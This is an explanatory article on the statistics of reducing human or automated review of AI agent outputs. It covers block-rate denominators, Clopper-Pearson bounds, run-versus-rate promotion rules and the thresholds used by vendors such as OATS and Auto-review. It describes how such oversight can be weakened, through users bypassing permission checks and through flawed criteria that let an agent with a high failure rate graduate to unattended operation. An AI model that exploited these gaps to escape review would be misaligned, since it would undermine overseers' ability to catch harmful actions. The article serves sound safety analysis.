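# How many clean reviews justify reducing oversight of a category of AI outputs

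## What is a block rate, and what does graduating a category mean?

Companies that deploy AI systems often check a model's output before it takes effect. The output may be a reply to a customer, a change to a program or a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). The checker is increasingly a second AI model, which passes or blocks each output. Most outputs pass. After some weeks, an operator reviews the record for one kind of output, finds few or no blocks, and wonders whether every output of that kind still needs checking. Whether the record justifies checking fewer is largely a statistical question, and the answer depends on what the record counts.

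### The review arrangement

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a fair example of the arrangement. It belongs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks by running commands and editing files itself. The product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, sets out the steps:

1. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it may read files and, depending on the settings, edit certain folders and run local commands.
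2. To do anything beyond that boundary, such as opening a new website or editing a file elsewhere, it has to request approval.
3. A separate reviewer agent reads a compact transcript and the exact request, then approves or denies it and gives a reason.
4. An approved action runs. After a denial the agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user.
5. The user can overrule a denial for one retry, and the retry goes through the reviewer again.

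Some operators always have a person review whatever passes an automated check. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends an automated first pass that filters out policy-violating actions before human reviewers see them.

An operator graduates a category of outputs by moving it to lighter review after it has built up a good record. Codex users can already do this by hand on a small scale. OpenAI advises them to add narrow rules, such as one that lets any command beginning with "cargo test" (which runs a program's tests) go ahead without review. A user who adds that rule because the reviewer has approved these commands for a month has graduated a category.

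### Why operators want less review

The more output there is, the longer human review takes, and agents produce a lot of it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that if every action gets the same depth of human attention, a fleet of agents can produce more than its reviewers can handle, and they start to skim. Newlin (2026), in *When to Let Your AI Employee Act Without Review*, written for the vendor of an AI assistant named Viktor, gives the example of an operations lead who spends forty minutes a day approving drafts, most of which have been fine for weeks.

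Reviewer fatigue can also lower the block rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But in an experiment Anthropic commissioned, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands the longer a session ran, as one would expect if they had stopped reading.

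People who tire of approval prompts loosen the controls themselves. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study that found a similar drift. New users let about 20 percent of sessions run on full automatic approval, and experienced users grant more autonomy. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the automated replacement for manual prompts, so they have an interest in these findings. Still, without a promotion rule, people often loosen controls informally and without thinking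 it through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends relaxing approval requirements based on demonstrated performance.

When the reviewer is a model, lighter review uses less computation, causes less delay, and wrongly blocks less of the operator's work. These savings are usually worth less than a morning of an employee's time.

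### Terms

A *category* is a defined class of outputs or actions, such as weekly sales summaries for an internal channel, that an operator reviews, and promotes or holds back, as a unit. A *violation* is an output that breaks the policy behind the review, whether or not the reviewer notices. Every output is either a violation or acceptable, and every review ends in a block or a pass, so there are four possible cases. Here they are with invented counts for 1,000 reviewed outputs.

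| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 15 (caught) | 5 (missed) | 20 |
| Acceptable | 10 (wrongly blocked) | 970 (rightly passed) | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The *violation rate*, *p*, is the true share of violations: 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent.
- The *block rate*, *b*, is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer blocks, rightly or wrongly: 25 in 1,000, or 2.5 percent.
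- The *catch rate*, *s*, is the share of violations that the reviewer blocks: 15 in 20, or 75 percent. Other names for it are sensitivity and recall. Some authors give the false-negative rate instead, which is 1 − *s*.
- The *false-block rate*, *f*, is the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer blocks: 10 in 980, or about 1 percent. Most papers call it the false-positive rate.

A *clean review* is one that ends without a block. The table has 975 of them, and in 5 the output was a violation. The operator normally sees only the bottom row. To split it into the two rows above, the operator needs an *audit sample*, which is a random sample of outputs, including passed ones, that a better or independent judge checks again.

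*Graduating* a category means reviewing only a sample of its outputs, or none, instead of every one. The *tolerable rate* is the highest violation rate at which the operator would accept that change. A *false graduation* occurs when a category is graduated even though its violation rate is above the tolerable rate.

Human reviewers can edit an output as well as pass or block it, so "clean" needs a more careful definition when people do the reviewing. Newlin counts a review as clean if nobody had to correct anything material, so changing a number or recipient breaks the streak but a formatting preference doesn't. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and agents, makes an edited approval a separate type of entry from approval and rejection, with an optional mark for whether the edit kept the original decision or replaced it.

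A reviewer can also approve an output that is partly wrong. AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, which documents a control system for agents that manage server clusters, gives the example of an on-call engineer who approves a request for more servers at two in the morning because the alert is real, although the agent has the cause slightly wrong. AIP therefore records the approval separately from a later verdict on the diagnosis, and only the verdict affects the agent's trust level. Two operators who both report "fifty clean reviews" may have counted different things, such as approvals or correct diagnoses.

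### Blocked out of how many?

A block rate depends on which actions are counted in the denominator. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and never went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, so the block rate was about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. After 4 of the denials the agent took a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

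Seven blocks give a block rate of about 1 percent if you count only the 720 reviewed actions, or 0.07 percent if you count all 10,000 actions. Trębacz and colleagues publish approval rates of 99.1 percent for actions that reached the reviewer and 99.93 percent for all actions. They caution that the ratios in the snapshot vary with the use and the configuration.

Only the 720 that Auto-review examined are evidence for graduation. The other 9,280 ended without a block because Auto-review never examined them. They may well be harmless, since the sandbox is meant to make them so, but counting them as clean reviews would make the record look almost fourteen times as long without any extra checking.

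The denominator also changes when an operator changes which actions reach the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Tools that only read or search pass automatically, as does anything that matches a user's own narrow allow rules. Edits inside the project folder also pass, because version control lets people inspect them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, the model that blocks actions. Suppose the operator in OpenAI's snapshot adds an allow rule that takes 360 routine, always-approved actions out of review. The block rate doubles from 7 in 720 to 7 in 360, or 1.9 percent, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

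A block rate also depends on the unit being counted. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a customer, about 10 percent of sessions include a denial. A session contains many actions, so the block rate per action could be well under 1 percent. If each session had 100 reviewed actions, and each action independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blocked, about 9.5 percent of sessions (1 − 0.999^100) would contain at least one block. The session length is hypothetical because Anthropic doesn't give one. A block rate is therefore usable only if it comes with its unit, category, and period, and a statement of which outputs the reviewer saw.

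### Samples, trials and bounds

The reviewed outputs are a *sample*, a limited set that the operator uses to estimate the block rate of the whole category, including outputs the model has not yet produced. One block in 50 reviews gives an estimate of 2 percent, but another 50 reviews from the same category might contain no blocks, or three.

Statisticians treat each review as a *trial* with two possible results. Trials are *independent* if, given the underlying rate, knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict another, as with coin tosses. The simple formulas assume independence. Fifty customer replies built on one template aren't independent, because a wrong price in the template makes all fifty wrong, so you learn little more from reading all of them than from reading one.

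The *upper confidence bound* on a rate is the highest value that the data do not rule out. Suppose you toss a coin of unknown bias five times and never see tails. A fair coin would do that one time in 32, or 3.1 percent of the time. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce the result less than 5 percent of the time, so you can rule out a tails rate of one half. A coin that lands tails 40 percent of the time would give the same clean record 7.8 percent of the time, so 40 percent remains possible. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is about 45 percent.

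The same reasoning applies to a category of outputs if tails stands for a violation and we assume, for now, that the reviewer never errs. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, warn that the bound is easy to misread as the chance that the next action fails. In the coin example, the 45 percent bound means that five tosses are too few to rule out a tails rate that high, not that we should expect tails 45 percent of the time. The 95 percent describes the method. If an operator computes such bounds for a great many categories, with independent trials, the true rate will exceed the bound in at most about one category in twenty.

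### Promotion rules in circulation

Published rules for graduation come in two kinds. A *run criterion* graduates a category after N clean reviews in a row and restarts the count at each block. A *rate criterion* graduates it when the estimated block rate, or the upper bound on that rate, is below a threshold. OpenAI uses both kinds of rule for a different purpose, which is to stop an agent that is repeatedly denied. Auto-review interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews. A single approval resets the count of consecutive denials to zero but lowers the count over the last 50 reviews by at most one.

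Most of the rules below come from vendors, and most count decisions by people. An operator with an automated reviewer would instead count the reviewer's passes and blocks.

Newlin uses a run criterion, under which an internal task graduates after ten consecutive clean runs and a task whose output outsiders see graduates after twenty. A human still checks one in five outputs from a graduated task. Irreversible external actions, including customer emails, stay under full review no matter how long the streak is.

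Another example is the Open Agent Trust System (OATS), a product of Taneja and Weber's company, Pheo Inc. OATS sits between an agent and the machine it works on, and keeps a separate count for each pairing of a resource and a class of action. An agent can therefore be trusted to write documentation in a code repository without being trusted to read passwords there. Each human approval adds one to the count, and a rejection resets it to zero. The default threshold for graduating is 10, but 13 of the 33 action classes never graduate, however high the count. Taneja and Weber themselves argue that a flat threshold of 10 is too low, and propose thresholds that depend on the operator's tolerance.

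Adjudon's *Auto-Approval*, another vendor's documentation, requires a pattern of outputs to have at least 50 observations and an approval rate of at least 95 percent, after which two different people must sign off. With exactly 50 observations, 48 approvals are enough, whether the two rejections came early or late. The rule covers only outputs the system has flagged for human review, and it can never overturn a block.

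AIP also uses a rate, the agent's accuracy over its last 50 human verdicts, with a partly correct diagnosis counting as one half. AIP stops requiring human approval when the agent reaches an accuracy of 0.92 and 50 executed requests, provided that the request passes a separate safety policy and the administrator has allowed that much autonomy for the resource. Administrators can change these defaults.

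Weber and Taneja (2026), who also wrote OATS, propose a rate criterion in *The Digital Apprentice*. They divide an agent's outputs for a single skill into successive windows of N and compute each window's correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. To move up a tier, the agent needs a correction rate at or below a set threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the operator has a validated quality scorer, enough outputs must also meet its standard. A person must authorize every promotion. The paper leaves N and the threshold to the operator. Read literally, the improvement requirement means a skill can't be promoted if it had no corrections in either window, because its rate can't fall below zero.

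AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes another vendor design, which gives each agent a weighted score out of 100 over a rolling window of 50 actions, based on measures such as accuracy and safety. The design promotes an agent only if its score stays above the threshold for the entire window. This is closer to a rate criterion, because an agent can make an isolated mistake and still keep its composite score above the threshold. But the score must never drop below the threshold during the window, which is similar to requiring a run.

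## How many clean reviews rule out a given violation rate?

Newlin graduates an internal task after ten clean runs, and Adjudon calls for at least fifty observations. Neither gives a violation rate for its number, but you can calculate one. The calculation is simplest if the reviewer never makes a mistake, the outputs are independent, and the operator decides how many to review before starting. Real reviewing rarely meets all of these conditions. Missed violations and repeated templates both make a clean record weaker evidence than it appears, so the numbers that follow are best read as minimums.

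### Records with no violations

If the violation rate is *p*, a single output is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*. The outputs are independent, so all *n* of them are acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which a clean record has exactly a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

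Solving for *p* gives the upper bound after *n* clean reviews:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Solving for *n* instead gives the number of clean reviews that rules out a rate of *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

To rule out a violation rate of 1 percent, the operator divides ln 0.05 (−2.9957) by ln 0.99 (−0.01005), which gives 298.07, and rounds up to 299 clean reviews. If the true rate is 1 percent, 298 reviews will all be clean 5.004 percent of the time, just above the 5 percent limit, and 299 reviews will all be clean 4.95 percent of the time.

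You can estimate the bound in your head as roughly 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is nearly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p* when *p* is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* for doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples above 30, but even at 20 it gives 15 percent, compared with an exact figure of 14.

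Eypasch and colleagues, writing for surgeons who reported no serious complications, calculated upper bounds on the rate of major vascular injuries in published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series had reported such an injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate of these injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, because some series included far more operations than others.

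| Violation rate to rule out | Clean reviews at 95% confidence | Rule of three | Clean reviews at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 600 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |

Taneja and Weber use the same formula to derive 29, 59, 149 and 598 clean reviews as possible replacements for their own product's flat threshold of ten.

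Ruling out a violation rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many clean reviews. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more. A category that produces 20 outputs per working day reaches 299 reviews in three weeks and 2,995 in thirty weeks. A weekly batch of ten outputs takes about thirty weeks to reach 299 and nearly six years to reach 2,995, so an operator can't realistically show a rate below 0.1 percent for that category by counting clean reviews.

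Some published tables give larger numbers because they use two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. Bland's *Detecting a single event* includes a table, prepared for a British Standards Institution study day, that gives an upper limit of 31 percent after ten clean cases. It suggests 350 cases to be fairly sure that the rate is below 1 percent, though the exact two-sided requirement is 368. An operator deciding whether to reduce review only needs to know that the rate isn't too high, so the one-sided bound is appropriate.

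Bland also uses the equation to calculate how many cases you need for a good chance of seeing an event. If the true violation rate is 1 percent, 229 reviews give about a 90 percent chance of at least one violation. The 299 in the table comes from the same calculation, using 95 percent instead of 90.

### What ten clean reviews leave open

After ten clean reviews the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9 percent. After the twenty that Newlin requires for work that outsiders see, it is 13.9 percent. (Newlin's rule is a run criterion, which is a different test from a fixed sample.)

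Ten clean reviews are weak evidence of a low violation rate because categories of very different quality often pass them. A category with a 1 percent violation rate produces ten acceptable outputs in a row 90 percent of the time. That falls to 60 percent of the time at a 5 percent violation rate and 35 percent at a 10 percent rate. Ten clean reviews become unusual only when a quarter of the outputs are violations, where they occur 5.6 percent of the time.

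As with the coin, the bound differs from a forecast for the next trial. The simplest estimate of the rate after ten clean reviews is zero. Taneja and Weber calculate that if you had considered every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely beforehand, the chance of a violation on the eleventh review would be 1 in 12, or about 8.3 percent. A different starting belief would give a different answer.

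A high bound can result from a small number of reviews rather than a bad category. Eypasch and colleagues point out that a small series of operations has a higher upper limit than a large one, even though the operation is no more dangerous. If two categories both had a true violation rate of 0.2 percent, one with ten clean reviews would have a bound of 25.9 percent, and one with 299 would have a bound of 1 percent.

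Using the bound as an estimate in later calculations is therefore risky, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that doing so to be conservative can backfire. Suppose an operator decides where to send reviewers by multiplying each category's bound by the harm a mistake would do. The operator will mostly send them to new categories, because those have the shortest records.

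*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose ten categories of equal size each have 299 clean reviews, so each has an upper bound of 1 percent. Together, the 2,990 clean reviews rule out an average rate above about 0.1 percent, because they would be extremely unlikely if the average were 1 percent. Any single category's rate could still be close to 1 percent.

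### Records that contain violations

Most long records include at least one violation, and the formula above doesn't cover them. The standard extension is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, from *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934), which applies the same reasoning to any number of violations. If the reviewer found *k* violations in *n* outputs, the upper bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer violations would have a 5 percent chance.

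With one violation, the equation is

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no violations. The second is the chance of exactly one, which could be any of the *n* outputs. Each further violation adds another term, and with no violations the equation reduces to the earlier one.

A spreadsheet can solve these equations. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as a percentile of the beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In Excel, the 95 percent upper bound is BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*). The paper uses this bound to test control software whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. The software is accepted only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the buyer will tolerate. An operator can use the same rule to decide whether to reduce oversight of a category.

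To rule out a violation rate of 1 percent, the operator needs 299 reviews with no violations, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three, or 1,049 with five. The observed rate has to be well below 1 percent in each case, such as 0.32 percent for two violations in 628 reviews.

An observed violation rate below the threshold isn't enough to rule out a true rate above it. OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review had 7 denials among 720 reviewed actions, or 0.97 percent. If all 720 belonged to a single category and each denial was a true violation, the upper bound on that category's violation rate would be 1.8 percent.

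Before the reviews begin, the operator has to choose how many violations to allow. An operator who plans for 299 clean reviews, finds one violation and then carries on to 473 has given the category two chances to pass. A category with a 1 percent violation rate would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

An agent with 48 approvals in 50 observations satisfies Adjudon's 95 percent rule. If we treat both rejections as violations, the observed violation rate is 4 percent, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 12 percent. With one violation in 50 the bound is 9.1 percent, and with none it is 5.8 percent. So even 50 reviews with no violations don't show that the true approval rate is above 95 percent. Showing that takes 59 reviews with no violations, 93 with one, or 124 with two.

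How often poor categories meet the rule also matters. A category with a true violation rate of 10 percent has two or fewer violations in its first 50 outputs about 11 percent of the time. At a true rate of 5 percent, this happens 54 percent of the time.

AIP's accuracy threshold of 0.92 over 50 verdicts allows four wrong diagnoses, which gives an upper bound of about 17 percent on the error rate. Both systems have protections besides the count, but "95 percent approval over 50 observations" does not prove that at most 5 percent of outputs are bad.

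### Wilson and Jeffreys intervals

The Wald interval is the simplest of several alternatives to Clopper-Pearson in statistics software. Its upper bound is the observed rate plus a multiple of the standard error. With no violations, the standard error is zero, so the upper bound is also zero, which ten clean reviews can't justify. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) likewise points out that the approximate methods commonly used in medicine don't work when a study has observed no adverse events.

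The Wilson interval avoids this problem by computing the standard error from each candidate rate rather than from the observed one. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and assumes a particular prior, but people often use it as an ordinary confidence interval. Brainder's *Confidence intervals for Bernoulli trials* gives a formula for the Jeffreys interval that is close to the Clopper-Pearson one, with *k* + ½ and *n* − *k* + ½ as the parameters of the beta distribution.

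The methods give noticeably different intervals on small samples. For 3 events in 10 trials, Park and Leemis list two-sided 95 percent intervals of 1.6 to 58.4 percent for Wald, 6.7 to 65.2 percent for Clopper-Pearson and 10.8 to 60.3 percent for Wilson. The table below applies one-sided versions of the three usable methods to the cases above.

| Method | Upper bound for 2 violations in 50 | Clean reviews that put the bound at or below 1% | Chance that a category at 1% passes with that many |
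|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 12.1% | 299 | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 11.4% | 268 | 6.8% |
| Jeffreys | 10.6% | 191 | 14.7% |

Clopper-Pearson is called "exact" because it guarantees that the true rate will exceed the bound no more than 5 percent of the time, whatever that rate is. Some regulators require exact intervals for this reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013), but these intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals come closer to 95 percent coverage on average over many possible rates, but can miss by more at any particular one. That is acceptable for describing a rate in a report. For graduation, I would use Clopper-Pearson, because choosing Jeffreys would nearly triple the chance of passing a category right at the 1 percent threshold.

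### Good categories that fail the test

A test that requires 299 clean reviews also often fails good categories, which then stay under full review unnecessarily. A category with a true violation rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the threshold, has no violations in 299 outputs only 74 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent, half the threshold, it passes only 22 percent of the time.

A test's *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of passing against the true violation rate. For an ideal test, the curve would stay at 100 percent up to the tolerable rate and then drop straight to zero. The curves of real tests slope down, and the curve for 299 clean reviews starts to fall at rates just above zero. The table gives points on the curves of four tests, all of which rule out a rate of 1 percent.

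| True violation rate | 299 reviews, none allowed | 473 reviews, up to 1 | 628 reviews, up to 2 | 1,049 reviews, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

All four tests give the same protection against a category with a 1 percent violation rate, but the larger tests are much less likely to fail a good category. For a category with a 0.1 percent rate, moving from the first test to the third cuts the chance of failure from 26 percent to under 3 percent, because a single violation no longer decides the result.

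The tests also differ in how low a category's true violation rate must be for it to pass 95 percent of the time. For 299 clean reviews, the rate must be about 0.017 percent, or one violation in 5,800 outputs. For 628 reviews with up to two violations, it is 0.13 percent, and for 1,049 with up to five, it is 0.25 percent. An operator who requires 299 clean reviews to show a rate below 1 percent is therefore, in effect, requiring a far lower rate for a category to pass reliably.

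The category is under full review anyway, so choosing the 628-review test over the 299-review test adds at most 329 reviews before it can graduate. The extra reviews are worthwhile for a busy category whose violation rate is probably around 0.1 or 0.2 percent. Categories just under the threshold still take many reviews to clear. For a category with a 0.5 percent violation rate to pass about four times in five, the operator needs roughly 1,950 reviews with up to 12 violations allowed.

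### The same arithmetic in AI safety benchmarks

AI developers face a similar problem when they test a model with prompts designed to provoke harmful output and find none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result proves for eight published sets of test prompts. Kaur's "false-certification probability", (1 − *p*)^*n*, is the chance that a model with a true harm rate of *p* produces no harmful output in *n* trials.

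At a harm rate of 1 percent, seven of the eight sets have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5 percent. At 0.1 percent, none of them is large enough. A model with that rate would get a clean result 73.1 percent of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 59.4 percent of the time on AdvBench, which has 520, and 12.2 percent of the time on the largest set, which has 2,100. At 0.01 percent, a model would get a clean result 36.8 percent of the time even on 10,000 prompts.

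These figures depend only on the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so they don't rank the benchmarks by quality. One of the eight, XSTest, uses its 250 prompts to measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, not whether it produces harmful output. Kaur recommends publishing the upper bound alongside the clean result. For AdvBench, that bound would be 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, which is more informative than "no harmful outputs observed".

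Kaur also applies the Clopper-Pearson method to a result with violations. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that the model's response was worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a two-sided interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and counted prompts rather than responses, so the interval covers the share of prompts that can produce a bad response. The share of responses that are bad is what matters to a user, and the interval doesn't cover it.

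Showing that a rate has improved takes many more trials than showing that it is low. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, with an 80 percent chance of success, takes about 3,679 prompts before the change and as many after it. This is a problem for the promotion rule in Weber and Taneja's *The Digital Apprentice*, which requires a skill's correction rate to be lower than it was three windows earlier. If each window holds 50 outputs, a skill whose true rate has halved from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would meet that requirement about 33 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent for a skill that had stayed at 1 percent.

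## Why is a run of clean reviews a different test from a low rate?

Suppose two operators each want ten clean reviews before they graduate a category. Ann decides in advance to review the next ten outputs and graduates the category only if all ten are clean. Ben keeps reviewing until ten in a row are clean. Both logs may end with ten clean reviews, but a category with a 20 percent violation rate has an 11 percent chance of passing Ann's test and will certainly pass Ben's if he keeps reviewing long enough.

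The 25.9 percent upper bound for ten clean reviews applies to Ann's fixed sample. Newlin's rule and OATS both work like Ben's. To see how much difference the waiting makes, assume again that outputs are independent and that the reviewer never errs, so that every block is a violation. (With an imperfect reviewer, the formulas below describe the block rate instead.)

### How long a category waits for a run

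Let *q* = 1 − *p* be the chance that a review is clean, and let E(*N*) be the average number of reviews it takes to get *N* clean ones in a row. The operator first needs *N* − 1 in a row, which takes E(*N* − 1) reviews on average, and then one more review. With probability *q* that review is clean and completes the run. With probability *p* it is a block, and the whole wait begins again:

E(*N*) = E(*N* − 1) + 1 + *p* × E(*N*)

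Moving the last term to the left and dividing by *q* gives E(*N*) = (E(*N* − 1) + 1)/*q*. A run of one therefore takes 1/*q* reviews on average, a run of two takes 1/*q* + 1/*q*², and so on. Adding up the series gives

E(*N*) = (1 − *q*^*N*) / (*p* *q*^*N*)

In *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, Mane (2023) gives the same formula with *p* and *q* swapped and notes that it agrees with the one in William Feller's probability textbook.

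At a 5 percent violation rate, *q*^10 is 0.599, so getting ten clean reviews in a row takes an average of 0.401/(0.05 × 0.599), or about 13 reviews. At a 20 percent violation rate, it takes about 42.

| True violation rate | Chance that the first 10 are all clean | Average reviews to reach 10 in a row | To reach 20 in a row | To reach 59 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 11 | 22 | 81 |
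| 5% | 60% | 13 | 36 | 392 |
| 10% | 35% | 19 | 72 | 5,000 |
| 20% | 11% | 42 | 429 | 2.6 million |

On average, a category with a 20 percent violation rate takes only about four times as long to reach ten clean reviews in a row as one with a 1 percent rate. If it produces 20 outputs a day, it qualifies for reduced oversight in a little over two days. Even a category in which half the outputs are violations qualifies after an average of 2,046 reviews.

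Longer runs separate good categories from bad ones much better. Any category will eventually produce 59 clean reviews in a row unless the reviewer blocks everything, but at a 20 percent violation rate this will probably take longer than the life of the product. With long runs, the categories to worry about are those at or just above the tolerable rate.

The number of reviews needed also varies widely around the average. For a run of 59 clean reviews at a 5 percent error rate, the mean is 392 reviews, and Mane's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 347. Half of all such categories complete the run within about 285 reviews.

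### Why the 95 percent bound no longer holds

Call each stretch of reviews an *attempt*. It ends either with a block or with the *N*th clean review in a row. Every attempt succeeds with probability *q*^*N*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026), which needs the same result for quantum computers, proves that the chance of exactly *m* failures before the first run is *q*^*N* (1 − *q*^*N*)^*m*. It follows that the chance of graduating within *a* attempts is

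1 − (1 − *q*^*N*)^*a*

This approaches 100 percent as *a* grows, for any category that is sometimes clean.

The 5 percent chance of error behind the fixed-sample bound applies to a single attempt. A category with a 5 percent violation rate has a 4.8 percent chance of producing 59 clean reviews on the first attempt. That chance rises to 14 percent within three attempts, 22 percent within five and 39 percent within ten. An auditor who sees only the last 59 entries in the log, and not the failed attempts, can't distinguish a run that took several attempts from a clean fixed sample.

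Even a short wait for a clean run makes false graduation much more likely. Suppose the operator wants 59 clean reviews in a row but gives up after 118 reviews. The run can finish at review 59, with probability *q*^59. It can also finish at any of the next 59 reviews if a block came immediately before the run. Each of those outcomes has probability *p* *q*^59. The total is *q*^59 (1 + 59*p*), which is 19 percent at a 5 percent violation rate. At that rate, doubling the number of reviews from 59 to 118 roughly quadruples the chance of false graduation.

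The operator can limit this by capping the number of attempts and requiring a longer run if the cap is higher. To keep the total chance of false graduation over *a* attempts to 5 percent, *q*^*N* at the tolerable rate must be no more than 1 − 0.95^(1/*a*).

| Attempts allowed | Run needed for a tolerable rate of 5% | Run needed for a tolerable rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 |
| 3 | 80 | 406 |
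| 5 | 90 | 457 |
| 10 | 103 | 525 |

A run of clean reviews can be a reasonable test if someone counts the attempts. Allowing five attempts instead of one makes the required run about 50 percent longer, which seems acceptable. With the longer run, a category whose violation rate is 0.1 percent passes the 1 percent test more than 99 percent of the time, after about 580 reviews. This is comparable to the fixed-sample test, which allows up to two violations in 628 reviews and which the same category passes 97 percent of the time.

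The cap has to mean something, though. If a category uses up its five attempts, it should stay under full review until somebody has changed the model, the prompt or the task. An operator who simply grants five more attempts has removed the cap. (Other tests remain valid without a cap even if the operator checks the record after every review.)

### The thresholds proposed for OATS

Taneja and Weber assign a fixed-sample threshold to each class of action, based on the failure rate an operator will tolerate for it. A rejection resets the OATS counter, so they use the waiting-time formula to calculate how many decisions a person would have to make to reach each threshold. The last column below adds the same calculation for an agent that fails at one-tenth of the tolerated rate.

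| Class of action | Tolerable failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Average decisions if the true rate equals the tolerable rate | Average decisions if the true rate is a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading, managing issues (8 classes) | 10% | 29 | 202 | 34 |
| Shell commands, boilerplate files, screen interaction (5 classes) | 5% | 59 | 392 | 69 |
| Business logic, dependencies, merges, typed input (7 classes) | 2% | 149 | 965 | 174 |
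| A stricter standard, with no class assigned to it | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | 697 |
| Credentials, deployments, destructive commands and other severe actions (13 classes) | 0% | never | – | – |

Taneja and Weber describe the 202 to 3,807 decisions, six to seven times the nominal threshold, as what the rule really requires. They are too pessimistic in concluding that, for actions an agent takes only rarely, the thresholds mostly serve to identify what nobody can responsibly automate. Their figures are for an agent whose failure rate exactly equals the tolerable rate, and the threshold is supposed to hold that agent back. A much better agent needs only about 17 percent more decisions than the threshold.

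The same numbers are also less reassuring than Taneja and Weber suggest, because they show how long a borderline agent takes to graduate by luck. Taneja and Weber warn that an operator with 100 separate counters, each tested at 95 percent confidence, should expect about five wrong graduations. That estimate would be right for agents at the tolerable failure rate if each counter had only one attempt. With unlimited resets, about half of the shell-command counters with a true failure rate of 5 percent will have graduated after 285 decisions each, and the rest will eventually graduate if the operator continues.

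Taneja and Weber say they have specified per-class thresholds but not yet built them into the product. They acknowledge that the default is still the flat run of ten clean reviews they criticize, which is between a third and a fifteenth of the evidence needed to meet their own tolerances. Under that default, an agent that gets one shell command in five wrong would be running them unattended after about 42 decisions. Taneja and Weber also acknowledge that the ledger counts only actions a person has approved, so it measures the failure rate under review rather than without it.

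### What the operator discards by restarting the count

A run criterion depends only on the reviews since the most recent block. For example, two categories could each have 1,000 reviews and a tolerable block rate of 1 percent. The first might have 994 clean reviews, then a block, then five clean reviews. The second might have 198 blocks scattered through 990 reviews, then ten clean reviews.

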